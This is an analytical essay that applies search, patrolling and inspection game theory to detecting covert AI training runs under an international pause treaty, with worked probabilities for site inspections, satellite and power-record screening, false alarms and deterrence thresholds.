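With 40 sites, four looks in each round and two objects, this is 16/820, or 2.0%, and the inspector can achieve it, while a single round of four looks has a 19% chance of finding at least one of two occupied sites. A rule that counts an inspection as successful only if it finds all the hardware would be almost impossible to meet.

Most AI cases probably lie between these models. Inspectors do not need to find every chip to stop a run, but finding one site may not be enough.

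### Simultaneous inspections

In the basic accumulation game, the inspector carries out all the inspections at once, so the evader cannot react. Sequential inspections give the evader time to respond.

Ruckle and Kikuta (2003), in *Special Classes of Quiet Accumulation Games*, study an evader who fills one site per turn while the inspector looks at one site per turn. In one of the cases they solve, the evader needs every site, so a single find ends the game. The value depends on whether the evader sees where the inspector has looked:

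- If the evader learns of a look only when it succeeds, the evader wins with probability (n − k)^k ÷ (n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)), where k is the number of turns.
- If the evader sees every look, the probability is n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k) ÷ n^(k + 1), which is at least as high.

With 40 sites and five turns, the inspector catches the evader 33.5% of the time if the evader cannot see which sites are inspected, and 32.5% if it can. The gap is wider with fewer sites. With ten, the figures are 90% and 85%. The inspector should never visit the same site twice if inspections are secret, but has to be willing to go back if the evader can see them, because the evader can then use a site that has just been cleared.

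If the inspector instead saves all five looks until the five sites are in use, and then makes them at the same time, the chance of detection with 40 sites rises to 51%. Early looks in the turn-by-turn game are less useful because the evader has filled only one or two sites. But training may begin while the inspector waits, and in practice the inspector won't know when the last site is ready.

Inspecting sites simultaneously helps most when finding one site does not reveal the others. Suppose a run occupies five of 40 sites and can continue with any four, so the inspector must find two to stop it. Inspecting four sites at once succeeds 7% of the time. If the inspector visits the same four sites one by one and the evader clears the other sites after the first is found, the chance of success is zero.

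There is also an argument for inspecting one site at a time. The searcher in the caching game relies on looking in sequence, because the depth of the first object limits how deep the second can be. Records at one training site might also point to others, and an inspector who has already used every look cannot follow them up. Visiting the selected sites on the same day and keeping a few looks in reserve seems a reasonable compromise, though it requires a separate team for each simultaneous inspection.

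### Training below the registration limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not require small clusters to be registered, so the option of splitting a training run across them matters in practice. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) judges that training spread over clusters below the registration limit was feasible at extra cost under the draft's original wording.

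The draft already prohibited this, since it counted any chips networked to work together as a cluster. But the ban was hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

In April 2026, MIRI therefore changed the definition. A cluster now has to be registered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many clusters. These estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

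Five times as many clusters are easier to find only if the condition derived earlier holds. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate buildings contains a cluster, inspectors visit 100 buildings at random, and α is 0.5. The chance of finding at least one cluster is then 4.9%. With five times as many clusters, it rises to 22%, but if α also falls to 0.1 because each cluster is smaller, it returns to 4.9%.

α could well be low, because a cluster below the limit is legal in itself and inspectors would have to show that it is part of a larger run. MIRI thinks that an inspection may find evidence linking one cluster to the rest, although an evader can make this difficult. More sites also need more technicians, any of whom could become a whistleblower. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion relies partly on the treaty's members having located nearly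 all existing AI chips at the start, so it would be weaker for a country whose chips were never fully counted.

### Workloads split among cloud providers

A developer who rents hardware can divide a run among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with people who split bank payments to stay below a reporting limit. They propose that cloud providers detect it as follows:

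1. Each provider records how much computation a job uses, how fast it runs and how quickly its machines exchange data. A job that exceeds a set limit on any of these counts as possible training. The limit on computation is far below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP where the law says 10^26.
2. Providers verify who their customers are and report large jobs to a central body, using identifiers instead of names.
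3. For each customer, an algorithm adds up jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total is too large or the combined speed too high, inspectors take a closer look.

Random inspections visit only a few sites, whereas this system would check every job at the participating providers, so an evader could not count on most of the pieces going unexamined. Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job can add activity to it but cannot reduce the computation it needs. They accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed runs, and think this is manageable because few companies can pay for frontier training.

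Seferis and Fist say the method fails if the parts of a run can be trained with almost no exchange of data, because nothing would then connect them. Small experiments have moved in that direction, but they consider it unproven for frontier models. If it became possible, they think monitoring built into the hardware might be necessary.

Seferis and Fist reason about what providers could detect, but they did not test the proposal on real workloads. The proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers share information, which they so far do only in part. The algorithm adds up each customer's jobs, so it also depends on identity checks that can recognise one developer behind several names. The proposal aims to slow evaders down, so that a run they would want to finish within 18 months takes three years or more.

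The largest gap is hardware that nobody rents out, because a company that trains in its own data centre does not appear in a cloud provider's records. A government could also order providers under its control not to report. In both cases, an inspectorate would still have to visit sites or examine chips.

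## Missed detections and false alarms

In the games so far, an inspector can miss a run but never suspects an innocent site, and before the first visit knows nothing about where the run is. A real inspectorate would probably start with satellite images, power records or other data collected from a distance. Such data can fail to reveal sites with forbidden training and can make hospitals and warehouses look suspicious. The detection rates in this section come from work on AI verification, and the theorem about alarms comes from the patrolling literature. The worked examples combine the two, using partly invented numbers.

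The natural scheme has two stages. The first uses remote data to flag some of the candidate sites. In the second, inspectors visit a few of the flagged sites. The first stage has a sensitivity, which is the share of sites with a hidden run that it flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent sites that it flags.

One precedent in arms control is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would authorise on-site inspections of events detected by remote sensors but is not on track to enter into force (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). In an AI treaty, satellite images could replace those sensors. Suppliers' documents could also help reveal hidden sites, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

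### What remote data can detect

How easily a data centre can be detected from a distance depends mainly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs fade as data centres get smaller. The most useful sign is the cooling equipment.

| Hardware | Power draw | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
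| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a single test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and a classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the test, and it would take 29 detections without a miss to be 95% confident that the classifier's sensitivity to them is at least 90%.

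Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10 MW figure rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if the evader conceals it.

Other work on satellite images concentrates on even larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. Even large halls can be hard to identify, but one with only trucks and loading areas visible around its edges is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using free, low-resolution images to spot land clearing and new buildings, and much sharper ones to count cooling units and their fans. By Koopmanschap and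 Barten's count, this project, which looked only for large sites, had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power.

At half of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 23 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites can probably find a site of that size. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, takes the same time at a site drawing about 1 MW, which is probably too small for satellites to find.

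The number of candidate sites also rises steeply as size falls. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals. For the largest sites, they added up the numbers reported by big technology companies and checked the total against the industry's power consumption. For all sizes together, they compared commercial counts, which imply totals from just under 5,000 to about 21,000. They expect to have missed many sites, especially small ones owned by the companies that use them and ones in China. The figures are three years old, and the industry has grown since.

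### Twenty thousand sites and twenty inspections

Suppose there are 20,000 candidate sites, the middle of the range for data centres above 0.1 MW, and two of them contain hidden runs. Remote screening has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The inspectorate can carry out 20 challenge inspections, and for now we assume that inspecting a site with a hidden run always reveals it.

1. Of the 19,998 innocent sites, screening flags 2%, or about 400.
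2. Of the two sites with runs, it flags 1.8 on average.
3. The inspectors draw 20 of the roughly 402 flagged sites at random, so each flagged site has a 5% chance of a visit.
4. To catch a given run, they need both a flag and a visit. The probability is 90% × 5%, or about 4.5%.

The chance of catching at least one of the two runs is 8.8%, which is poor, but without screening the chance of catching a given run would be 20/20,000, or 0.1%. Screening makes each inspection 45 times as effective, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (0.9/0.02).

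As long as flagged sites greatly outnumber inspections, the chance of catching a given run is approximately

α × k × s ÷ (N × f)

where k is the number of inspections, s the sensitivity, N the number of candidate sites and f the false positive rate. The next table changes one part of the scheme at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of catching a given run |
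|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 400 | 5.0% |
| Inspections double to 40 | 400 | 9.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 1% | 200 | 9.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.2% | 40 | 44% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.2%, but sensitivity falls to 60% | 40 | 30% |

Reducing false positives helps most. Sensitivity is already 90%, so raising it to 100% adds only half a percentage point, whereas the false positive rate can still fall tenfold or more. The last row suggests that an inspectorate that can make few inspections should flag only the most suspicious sites, even if this means missing more runs, because there is no benefit in flagging 400 sites when it can visit only 20.

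Knowing which country to search has a similar effect. Pilz and Heim put China's share of the world's data centres at roughly 20%. If both runs were in a country with that share and inspectors made all 20 inspections there, screening would flag only 80 innocent sites and the chance of catching a given run would be 22%.

The 2% figure is optimistic. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. If all 20,000 candidates are data centres, even a perfect data-centre classifier would flag every one. The inspectorate would need other evidence, such as registers, suppliers' documents or power records, to clear 19,600 of them.

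Power records could help distinguish data centres from most commercial buildings, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. They are less help in distinguishing data centres from other steady users, of which Koopmanschap and Barten list many, including smelters, paper mills, cold stores and 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Utilities would also have to hand over the records.

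Even a crude second test can help a lot. Suppose power records flag 90% of hidden runs and 10% of innocent sites, and the inspectorate chooses only from sites that both the images and the power records flag. Sensitivity falls to 81%, but the number of innocent sites flagged falls from 400 to 40 when both tests are required. The chance of catching a given run rises from 4.5% to 40%.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe imagery and power data as independent, but I doubt this is fully true for innocent sites. A hospital, for example, has large chillers and draws power all night, so both tests could flag it. If power records wrongly flagged a quarter of the innocent sites that images had flagged, 100 would remain and the chance of catching a given run would be 16%.

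Repeated rounds of inspection also help. If a run and all the flags last for ten rounds of 20 inspections each, choosing flagged sites at random every round catches the run with a probability of 36%. Excluding sites already visited raises this to 45%, provided that the run cannot move. Neither method can exceed 90%, because screening never flags 10% of runs. Inspecting a few unflagged sites would hardly change this, since two random inspections among 19,600 such sites would find a given run there only about once in 10,000 attempts.

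### Evaders who choose small sites

The example assumes that sensitivity is 90% everywhere, but the classifier's results suggest that it varies by type of site. An evader who knows this would pick a type of site that screening often misses.

Suppose screening has a sensitivity of 90% for the 1,000 large sites among the 20,000 candidates and 10% for the 19,000 small ones, with a false positive rate of 2% for both. It then flags about 20 innocent large sites and 380 innocent small ones. If the inspectors use all 20 looks on flagged large sites, a run at a small site will not be caught. To make a run equally risky at either type of site, they have to use nearly all their looks on small sites, and the guaranteed chance of catching a given run falls to 0.5%.

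The same effect appears in the search games with hard and easy sites, where inspectors spent most of their budget on the hard sites. The assumption here is that a small site suits the evader as well as a large one. But the same run takes ten times as long with a tenth of the chips, which gives inspectors more rounds to find it.

If the sensitivity at small sites were 2%, the same as the false positive rate, a flag there would provide no information. Zero detections out of four is consistent with a sensitivity that low.

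### Patrolling with alarm signals

A flag in this example points to one site. Many real alarms point only to an area, such as an alarm triggered by a rise in power use somewhere on a regional grid. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2017) was the first paper to add such alarms to a patrolling game.

Their patroller moves around a network of places, some of which are targets. Each target has a value and a deadline, the number of turns an attack there takes. The attacker can watch the patroller before striking. An attack triggers one of several signals, and both players know the probability p(s | t) that an attack on target t produces signal s. The patroller sees the signal but not which target is under attack.

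A small example shows how much such a signal helps. An evader uses one of three sites, A, B or C, and inspectors can reach only one site after an alarm. A run at A always triggers signal 1, a run at C always triggers signal 2, and a run at B triggers either with equal probability. Suppose the inspectors go to A with probability x after signal 1, to C with probability x after signal 2, and otherwise to B. They catch a run at A or C with probability x, and a run at B with probability 1 − x. The best choice is x = 1/2, which gives a detection probability of 1/2 at every site. The best guaranteed probability would be 1/3 without signals, and 1 if the signals identified the site.

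For larger games, Basilico and colleagues compute the response as follows:

1. For each starting place and signal, list the routes on which the patroller reaches every target on the route before its deadline.
2. Discard any route that covers only some of the targets on another route, and keep the quickest way of covering each set.
3. Choose the probability of taking each route after each signal so that the attacker's best target is worth as little as possible. This is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
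4. Repeat for every starting place and pick the best one.

The first two steps are the hard ones because the number of possible sets of targets can double with each additional target. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard even with a single signal and a network without loops, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In the hardest tests, the exact method handled about 16 targets. The paper also solves a model of the Expo 2015 site in Milan with about 170 targets. A faster approximate method achieved at least 80% of the best result wherever the two could be compared.

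An AI inspectorate would avoid much of this difficulty. Its teams can fly between sites, and if a run lasts months, they can usually reach any flagged site in time. The main constraint is then the number of inspections rather than the route. Travel time would still matter for a run of two or three days.

In the paper's model, if every attack triggers a signal and there are no false alarms, the patroller should wait at the best-placed point and respond to signals rather than patrol. Leaving that point can only help the attacker, who watches and strikes when the patroller is somewhere worse.

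Waiting can remain the best plan even if the alarm misses some attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a patroller at the best point reaches every attack that triggers a signal, while one at the second-best point stops only half. Waiting is optimal in that example as long as the alarm misses at most half of attacks. In the Expo model, waiting was still optimal when the alarm missed 30%.

The equivalent for an inspectorate would be to visit sites only after an alarm. In the earlier example with 40 sites, ten random visits caught a five-month run 22% of the time. An alarm that identified the right site and never went off falsely would do better even if it missed three-quarters of runs.

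This result depends on there being no false alarms, which is the assumption that least fits remote data on AI sites. Basilico and colleagues leave false alarms to future work, and suggest that a patroller who faces them might respond to an alarm only with some probability. The inspectors in the example with 20,000 sites already do this, since they visit only one flagged site in 20.

### False alarms created by the evader

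An evader who knows that flagged sites outnumber inspections has a reason to trigger more flags. The next table shows the effect of extra false alarms when inspectors cannot tell them from other flags. The last column assumes that each extra alarm has to appear in both images and power records.

| Extra false alarms | Images only | Images and power records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 40% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 20% |
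| 100 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 400 | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The better scheme loses far more because it depends on a short list of suspects. After 100 extra alarms, the inspectorate would need 25 inspections instead of 20 to get the weaker scheme back to 4.5%, but 69 to get the better one back to 40%. It should therefore expect flooding the screening with alarms to become more attractive as the screening improves.

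Requiring two kinds of evidence still gives some protection. If the 100 extra alarms appear only in the images, checking them against the power records rules out about 90 of them, and the chance of catching a given run is 32%.

Fixed quotas for each country make flooding more effective. Suppose the evader's country has a fifth of the candidate sites and so gets four of the 20 inspections. With 100 extra alarms there, the chance of catching a given run falls to 2.0%, compared with 3.6% if the inspectorate draws all 20 sites from a single worldwide list. Allotting each country inspections in proportion to its flags avoids this.

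Flooding also carries a risk for the evader. If about 500 flagged sites included 100 extra false alarms, the inspectors would visit four of these on average. If they could recognise each one they visited as deliberate half of the time, they would have an 88% chance of exposing the flooding, far more than the 3.6% chance of catching a given run.

That deters an evader only if creating false alarms is itself a violation. Older bilateral treaties offer a model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. All ten clauses against interfering with another state's monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral agreements, so a worldwide AI treaty with such clauses would be new.

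### Who may order an inspection

Someone must order an inspection of a flagged site. Under the draft treaty, MIRI expects Executive Council members to be able to use both random inspections and inspections based on a party's suspicion. If the evader were a member that could block every inspection, inspections would have no chance of detecting it, however good the satellite images were.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They therefore propose that anomalies in monitoring data automatically trigger inspections, so that no state has to make an accusation. The monitoring would cover power grids, chip exports and cloud services. States could also request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities.

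In the example, a working automatic trigger would raise the chance of catching a run in a protected country from zero to 4.5%. Not every anomaly could lead to an inspection, because there would be 400 anomalies and 20 inspections. Choosing randomly among the flagged sites seems the simplest solution. It would also let an inspectorate describe a visit as the result of a lottery, which is less insulting than an accusation.

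An evader that learns the exact level at which a fixed trigger flags a site may be able to stay just below it, a weakness that a published lottery lacks. The inspectorate could instead make the chance of a visit rise gradually with the strength of the evidence, so that no level is safe. Calibrating the triggers, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave to later work, seems to me the hardest part of their proposal.

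Automatic triggers would also send inspectors to many innocent sites. In the example, an average of 19.9 of the 20 visits are to sites with no unauthorised run, and the inspectorate makes about 220 visits for every run it catches. Inspecting a randomly chosen flagged site is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a run is at least 222 times the harm of a wasted visit. With both images and independent power records, this ratio falls to 25.

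A false accusation is much worse than a wasted visit, since it could lead to sanctions or the end of the treaty. Suppose inspectors wrongly find a violation at 1% of the innocent sites they visit. In each round of 20 inspections, they would make on average 0.20 false accusations and 0.09 correct ones, so 69% of their accusations would be wrong.

Fewer than 10% of accusations would be wrong only if inspectors misjudged no more than about one innocent site in 2,000. With better screening, based on images and independent power records, a 1% error rate on site would make about 20% of accusations wrong instead of 69%.

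The inspectorate could also send a second team before accusing anyone. If both teams always recognise a real run and their errors are independent, the share of wrong accusations in the original example falls from 69% to about 2%. Two teams that rely on the same faulty test would make the same mistakes, so the second should use a different method.

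## How much detection is enough to deter

Search and patrolling games assume that the evader will go ahead with a training run. They give the probability of detecting the run, but not whether that probability would deter the evader. Inspection games also let the evader comply. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) give the example of a submarine hiding from a destroyer. The submarine breaks no rule, so finding it is a search problem, whereas an inspectorate mainly wants to deter violations. The theorems below come from the literature on inspection games, and the training-run examples apply them with invented numbers.

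### Dresher's game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In an AI version, inspectors watch one data centre for n months and may inspect it in k of them. The evader carries out at most one forbidden run, which takes one month. An inspection in that month always reveals the run. The evader sees every visit, so it knows how many inspections are left.

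The inspector's payoff is +1 for catching a run, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the evader complies throughout. The evader's payoff is the opposite. Let v(n, k) be the value of the game, which here means the inspector's expected payoff and not a probability. The first month then looks like this:

| | Evader complies this month | Evader carries out the run |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, k − 1) | +1 |
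| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, k) | −1 |

After a month of compliance, the two sides play the same game with one fewer month and, if the inspector used one, one fewer inspection. Once no inspections are left, the evader can safely start the unauthorised run, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there is an inspection for every month, the evader complies, so v(n, n) = 0.

With two months and one inspection, the left column of the table contains −1 and 0. If the inspector visits in the first month with probability p, the expected payoff is −p when the evader waits and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when it acts at once. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3. At any other p, one of the two replies is better for the evader.

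The same method solves longer games. S(n, k) denotes the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k), where C(n, i) is defined as before.

1. The inspector visits in the first month with probability p = S(n − 1, k − 1) ÷ S(n, k). Because S(n, k) = S(n − 1, k − 1) + S(n − 1, k), the probability of staying away is S(n − 1, k) ÷ S(n, k).
2. If the evader acts at once, the inspector expects p − (1 − p). The two sums in this difference are identical except for one term, so the result is −C(n − 1, k) ÷ S(n, k).
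3. If the evader waits, the inspector expects p × v(n − 1, k − 1) + (1 − p) × v(n − 1, k). Putting in the formula for games that are one month shorter gives −[C(n − 2, k − 1) + C(n − 2, k)] ÷ S(n, k). The two terms in the brackets add up to C(n − 1, k), so this is the same figure as in step 2.

Timing therefore gains the evader nothing, and the value is

v(n, k) = −C(n − 1, k) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)]

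Dresher gave this formula but not the inspection probabilities. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives them and proves that the evader can keep the inspector's expected payoff from exceeding the formula's value. Over 12 months, that value is −165/299 (about −0.55) with three inspections and −462/2,510 (about −0.18) with six.

| Inspections in 12 months | Value of the game | Chance of a visit in the first month |
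|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% |
| 3 | −0.55 | 22% |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% |
| 9 | −0.01 | 49% |

With three inspections in 12 months, inspectors catch a run in the first month 22% of the time and miss it 78% of the time, a difference of −0.55. An evader can also wait for the inspections to run out. Under the inspector's best plan, there is a 55% chance that they run out before the last month, which leaves the evader a month in which no inspector can come. To keep that chance down, the inspector starts slowly, with a 22% chance of inspecting in the first month compared with an average of 25% a month if all three inspections were used.

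The evader gains from counting visits. If it could not see them, an inspector with six inspections could inspect each month with a probability of 50%, and the evader's expected gain from a run would be zero. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set the frequency of inspections instead of their number, with a public randomising device deciding each time whether to inspect. A coin toss every month would require six inspections a year on average and reduce the evader's expected gain from 0.18 to zero, even if the evader saw every visit. The inspectorate would need some spare capacity, because the coin would call for nine or more inspections in about 7% of years.

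Heavier penalties also reduce the evader's expected gain. With three inspections, it falls from 0.55 to 0.17 if the evader loses five times as much from detection as it gains from an undetected run, and to 0.05 if it loses ten times as much. The expected gain never reaches zero while the number of inspections is fixed and smaller than the number of months, because the evader can always comply and hope that the inspections run out.

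Von Stengel extends the game to evaders who may violate several times, with a different reward for each success. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. If the penalty is always proportional to the reward at stake, the inspector's best plan does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is convenient because the inspector would not know that number. A training run completed in monthly instalments could have a similar structure.

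### The deterrence threshold

Under Dresher's payoffs, the inspector would rather catch a violation (+1) than see none (0). In reality, a detected violation usually means that the inspection regime has failed and that both sides would have been better off with compliance. The game theorist Michael Maschler introduced this preference for compliance in the 1960s, and it is now a standard assumption. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so each side needs its own payoffs.

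For the evader, three payoffs matter. Let G be its gain from an undetected violation, V the value of compliance and L its payoff if inspectors catch it. With a detection probability of P, a violation is worth (1 − P) × G + P × L on average. The evader prefers to comply if this is no more than V, which requires

P ≥ (G − V) ÷ (G − L)

Suppose compliance is worth 0 and an undetected run is worth 1. If a detected run is worth −1, the threshold probability of detection is 50%. If it is worth −4, the threshold is 20%. Making compliance more attractive also lowers the threshold. If a country that complies receives benefits worth 0.5, perhaps access to chips or to other countries' models, and a detected run is worth −1, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%.

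The formula also gives the penalty needed to deter a run at the detection probabilities in the earlier examples. Compliance is again worth 0.

| Earlier example | Chance of detection | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sites, satellite images, 20 inspections | 4.5% | 21 |
| 25 sites, five looks | 11% | 8.1 |
| 40 sites, five-month run, two random visits a month | 22% | 3.5 |
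| 20,000 sites, images and power records, 20 inspections | 40% | 1.5 |

A loss of 21 times the gain may be impossible to impose on a government that expects a decisive advantage from its model. All these figures also assume that the run is at one of the listed sites.

The table assumes that a detected evader loses the model in addition to being penalised. In the earlier example with 40 sites and evidence that lasts six months, fresh random visits catch a run in progress 22.4% of the time and find it afterwards 20.3% of the time. If the evader loses the model in both cases, a penalty of 1.3 times the model's value is enough to deter. If the evader keeps a model discovered only after the run, the penalty must be 1.8 times its value. If inspectors can discover runs only afterwards and the evader keeps the model, even certain detection does not deter when the penalty is smaller than the model's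 value.

False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter violations because they make compliance less valuable. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes false alarms in its condition for compliance. Suppose an undetected run is worth 1 to a country, a detected run is worth −4, and compliance without false alarms is worth 0. The threshold is then 20%. If a country that complies faces a 10% chance of a false accusation worth −2, compliance is worth −0.2 and the threshold rises to 24%.

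Sometimes detection is certain but may come late. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a game in which a final inspection always reveals a violation and the inspector can make one earlier visit. Suppose the final inspection is at the end of the year and the earlier visit can take place after one, two or three quarters. The evader gains the same amount for each quarter the violation goes undetected, then receives a fixed penalty. The inspector's best strategy is to choose the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation then lasts at most 1.83 quarters on average, so a penalty of more than 1.83 times the quarterly gain deters the evader.

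If the penalty is more than twice the quarterly gain, the inspector can announce that it will always come at mid-year, because no violation could then last longer than two quarters. Random timing matters most when penalties are only just large enough to deter.

An inspectorate will rarely know G, V and L well enough to tell whether it is above the threshold. In many of the games that Avenhaus and Krieger solve, this does not affect the choice of plan, because the best plan against an evader who is sure to violate is also among the best against one who might comply. This is a good reason to use the plans from search and patrolling games even when the aim is to deter.

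### What commitment adds

If the evader is deterred this month, a visit will find nothing, so the inspector would rather save it for later. But an evader who expects the inspector to save the visit has a reason to violate. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, both therefore act at random, and some violations take place.

Maschler's solution was to let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities and commit to them. The standard survey, *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), calls this inspector leadership. Von Stengel describes the inspector as using a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect in each period, with odds that the other side can verify. The inspector then cannot hold back an inspection just because it expects compliance.

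Commitment can make a large difference. Suppose again that there are 12 months. If a violation is missed, the inspector loses 1 and the evader gains 1. If it is caught, the inspector loses 0.5 and the evader loses 1.

| Inspections in 12 months | Inspector's expected loss without commitment | Inspector's expected loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The inspection probabilities and the evader's expected gain are the same in both columns. But with commitment, the evader complies as long as any inspections remain and violates only if they run out, so the inspector never catches anyone. At exactly these probabilities the evader is indifferent between complying and violating, so in practice the inspector would announce slightly higher ones to make complying the better choice.

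Announcing the best plan helps here because both sides want to avoid a detected violation, whereas it made no difference in the zero-sum games described earlier. Avenhaus and Okada extend the idea to evidence that can mislead. Their inspector announces both how it will inspect and which observations will trigger an alarm. They report that various international safeguards systems already follow this principle.

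Stackelberg security games, which lie behind the airport and air-marshal schedules mentioned earlier, apply commitment to many targets at once. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using such games to oversee AI. They suggest three uses:

- Auditors would decide which training data and human feedback to recheck for deliberate corruption.
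- Evaluators would divide their time between fields such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release.
- Companies that run several models would decide which model to trust with which task.

The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and none of the three uses involves looking for hidden training runs. Kim and colleagues say that estimating payoffs is a main difficulty. This would be at least as hard for an inspectorate, which would have to estimate what a secret model is worth to a foreign government.

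If the payoffs were known, the method would extend easily to training runs. The attacker in a standard security game always attacks something, so the extension adds compliance as an option. To deter a run, the chance of detection at each site must reach that site's threshold. If the threshold is the same everywhere, the number of looks needed is the threshold times the sum of all the 1/α_i, from the earlier formula for sites with different detection probabilities. In the example with five easy and 20 hard sites, a threshold of 20% requires 9.1 looks, and a threshold of 50% requires 22.8. Sites too small for a run to be worth more than compliance need no looks.

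### A pause with a deadline for detection

Detection deters a violation only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduced this idea into inspection games as a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation and still meet an agreement's aims. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies a similar idea to AI. In Gan's scenario, two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause work on AI capabilities for 36 months while they continue safety research. Either can secretly resume development.

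Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 to a country and control over advanced AI is worth 4. The countries share the 4 equally unless only one advances. The assumed risk of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

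The model then works as follows:

1. The countries choose how intensively to monitor each other. If one of them cheats, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).
2. Only a finding within the response window, w, counts. It lets the other country resume development, which leads to a race. This threat is credible because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6).
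3. The deterrence threshold is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%.
4. To reach 32% within the window, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the countries need 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months.
5. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month.
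6. Steps 4 and 5 are compatible only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

The follower's window is the time the follower would need to overtake the paused leader. This window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later progresses faster. Gan also assumes that the leader's window stays at 12 months.

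| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the payoff in the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race. This happens at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause, although neither country has cheated and the gap in capability has not changed.

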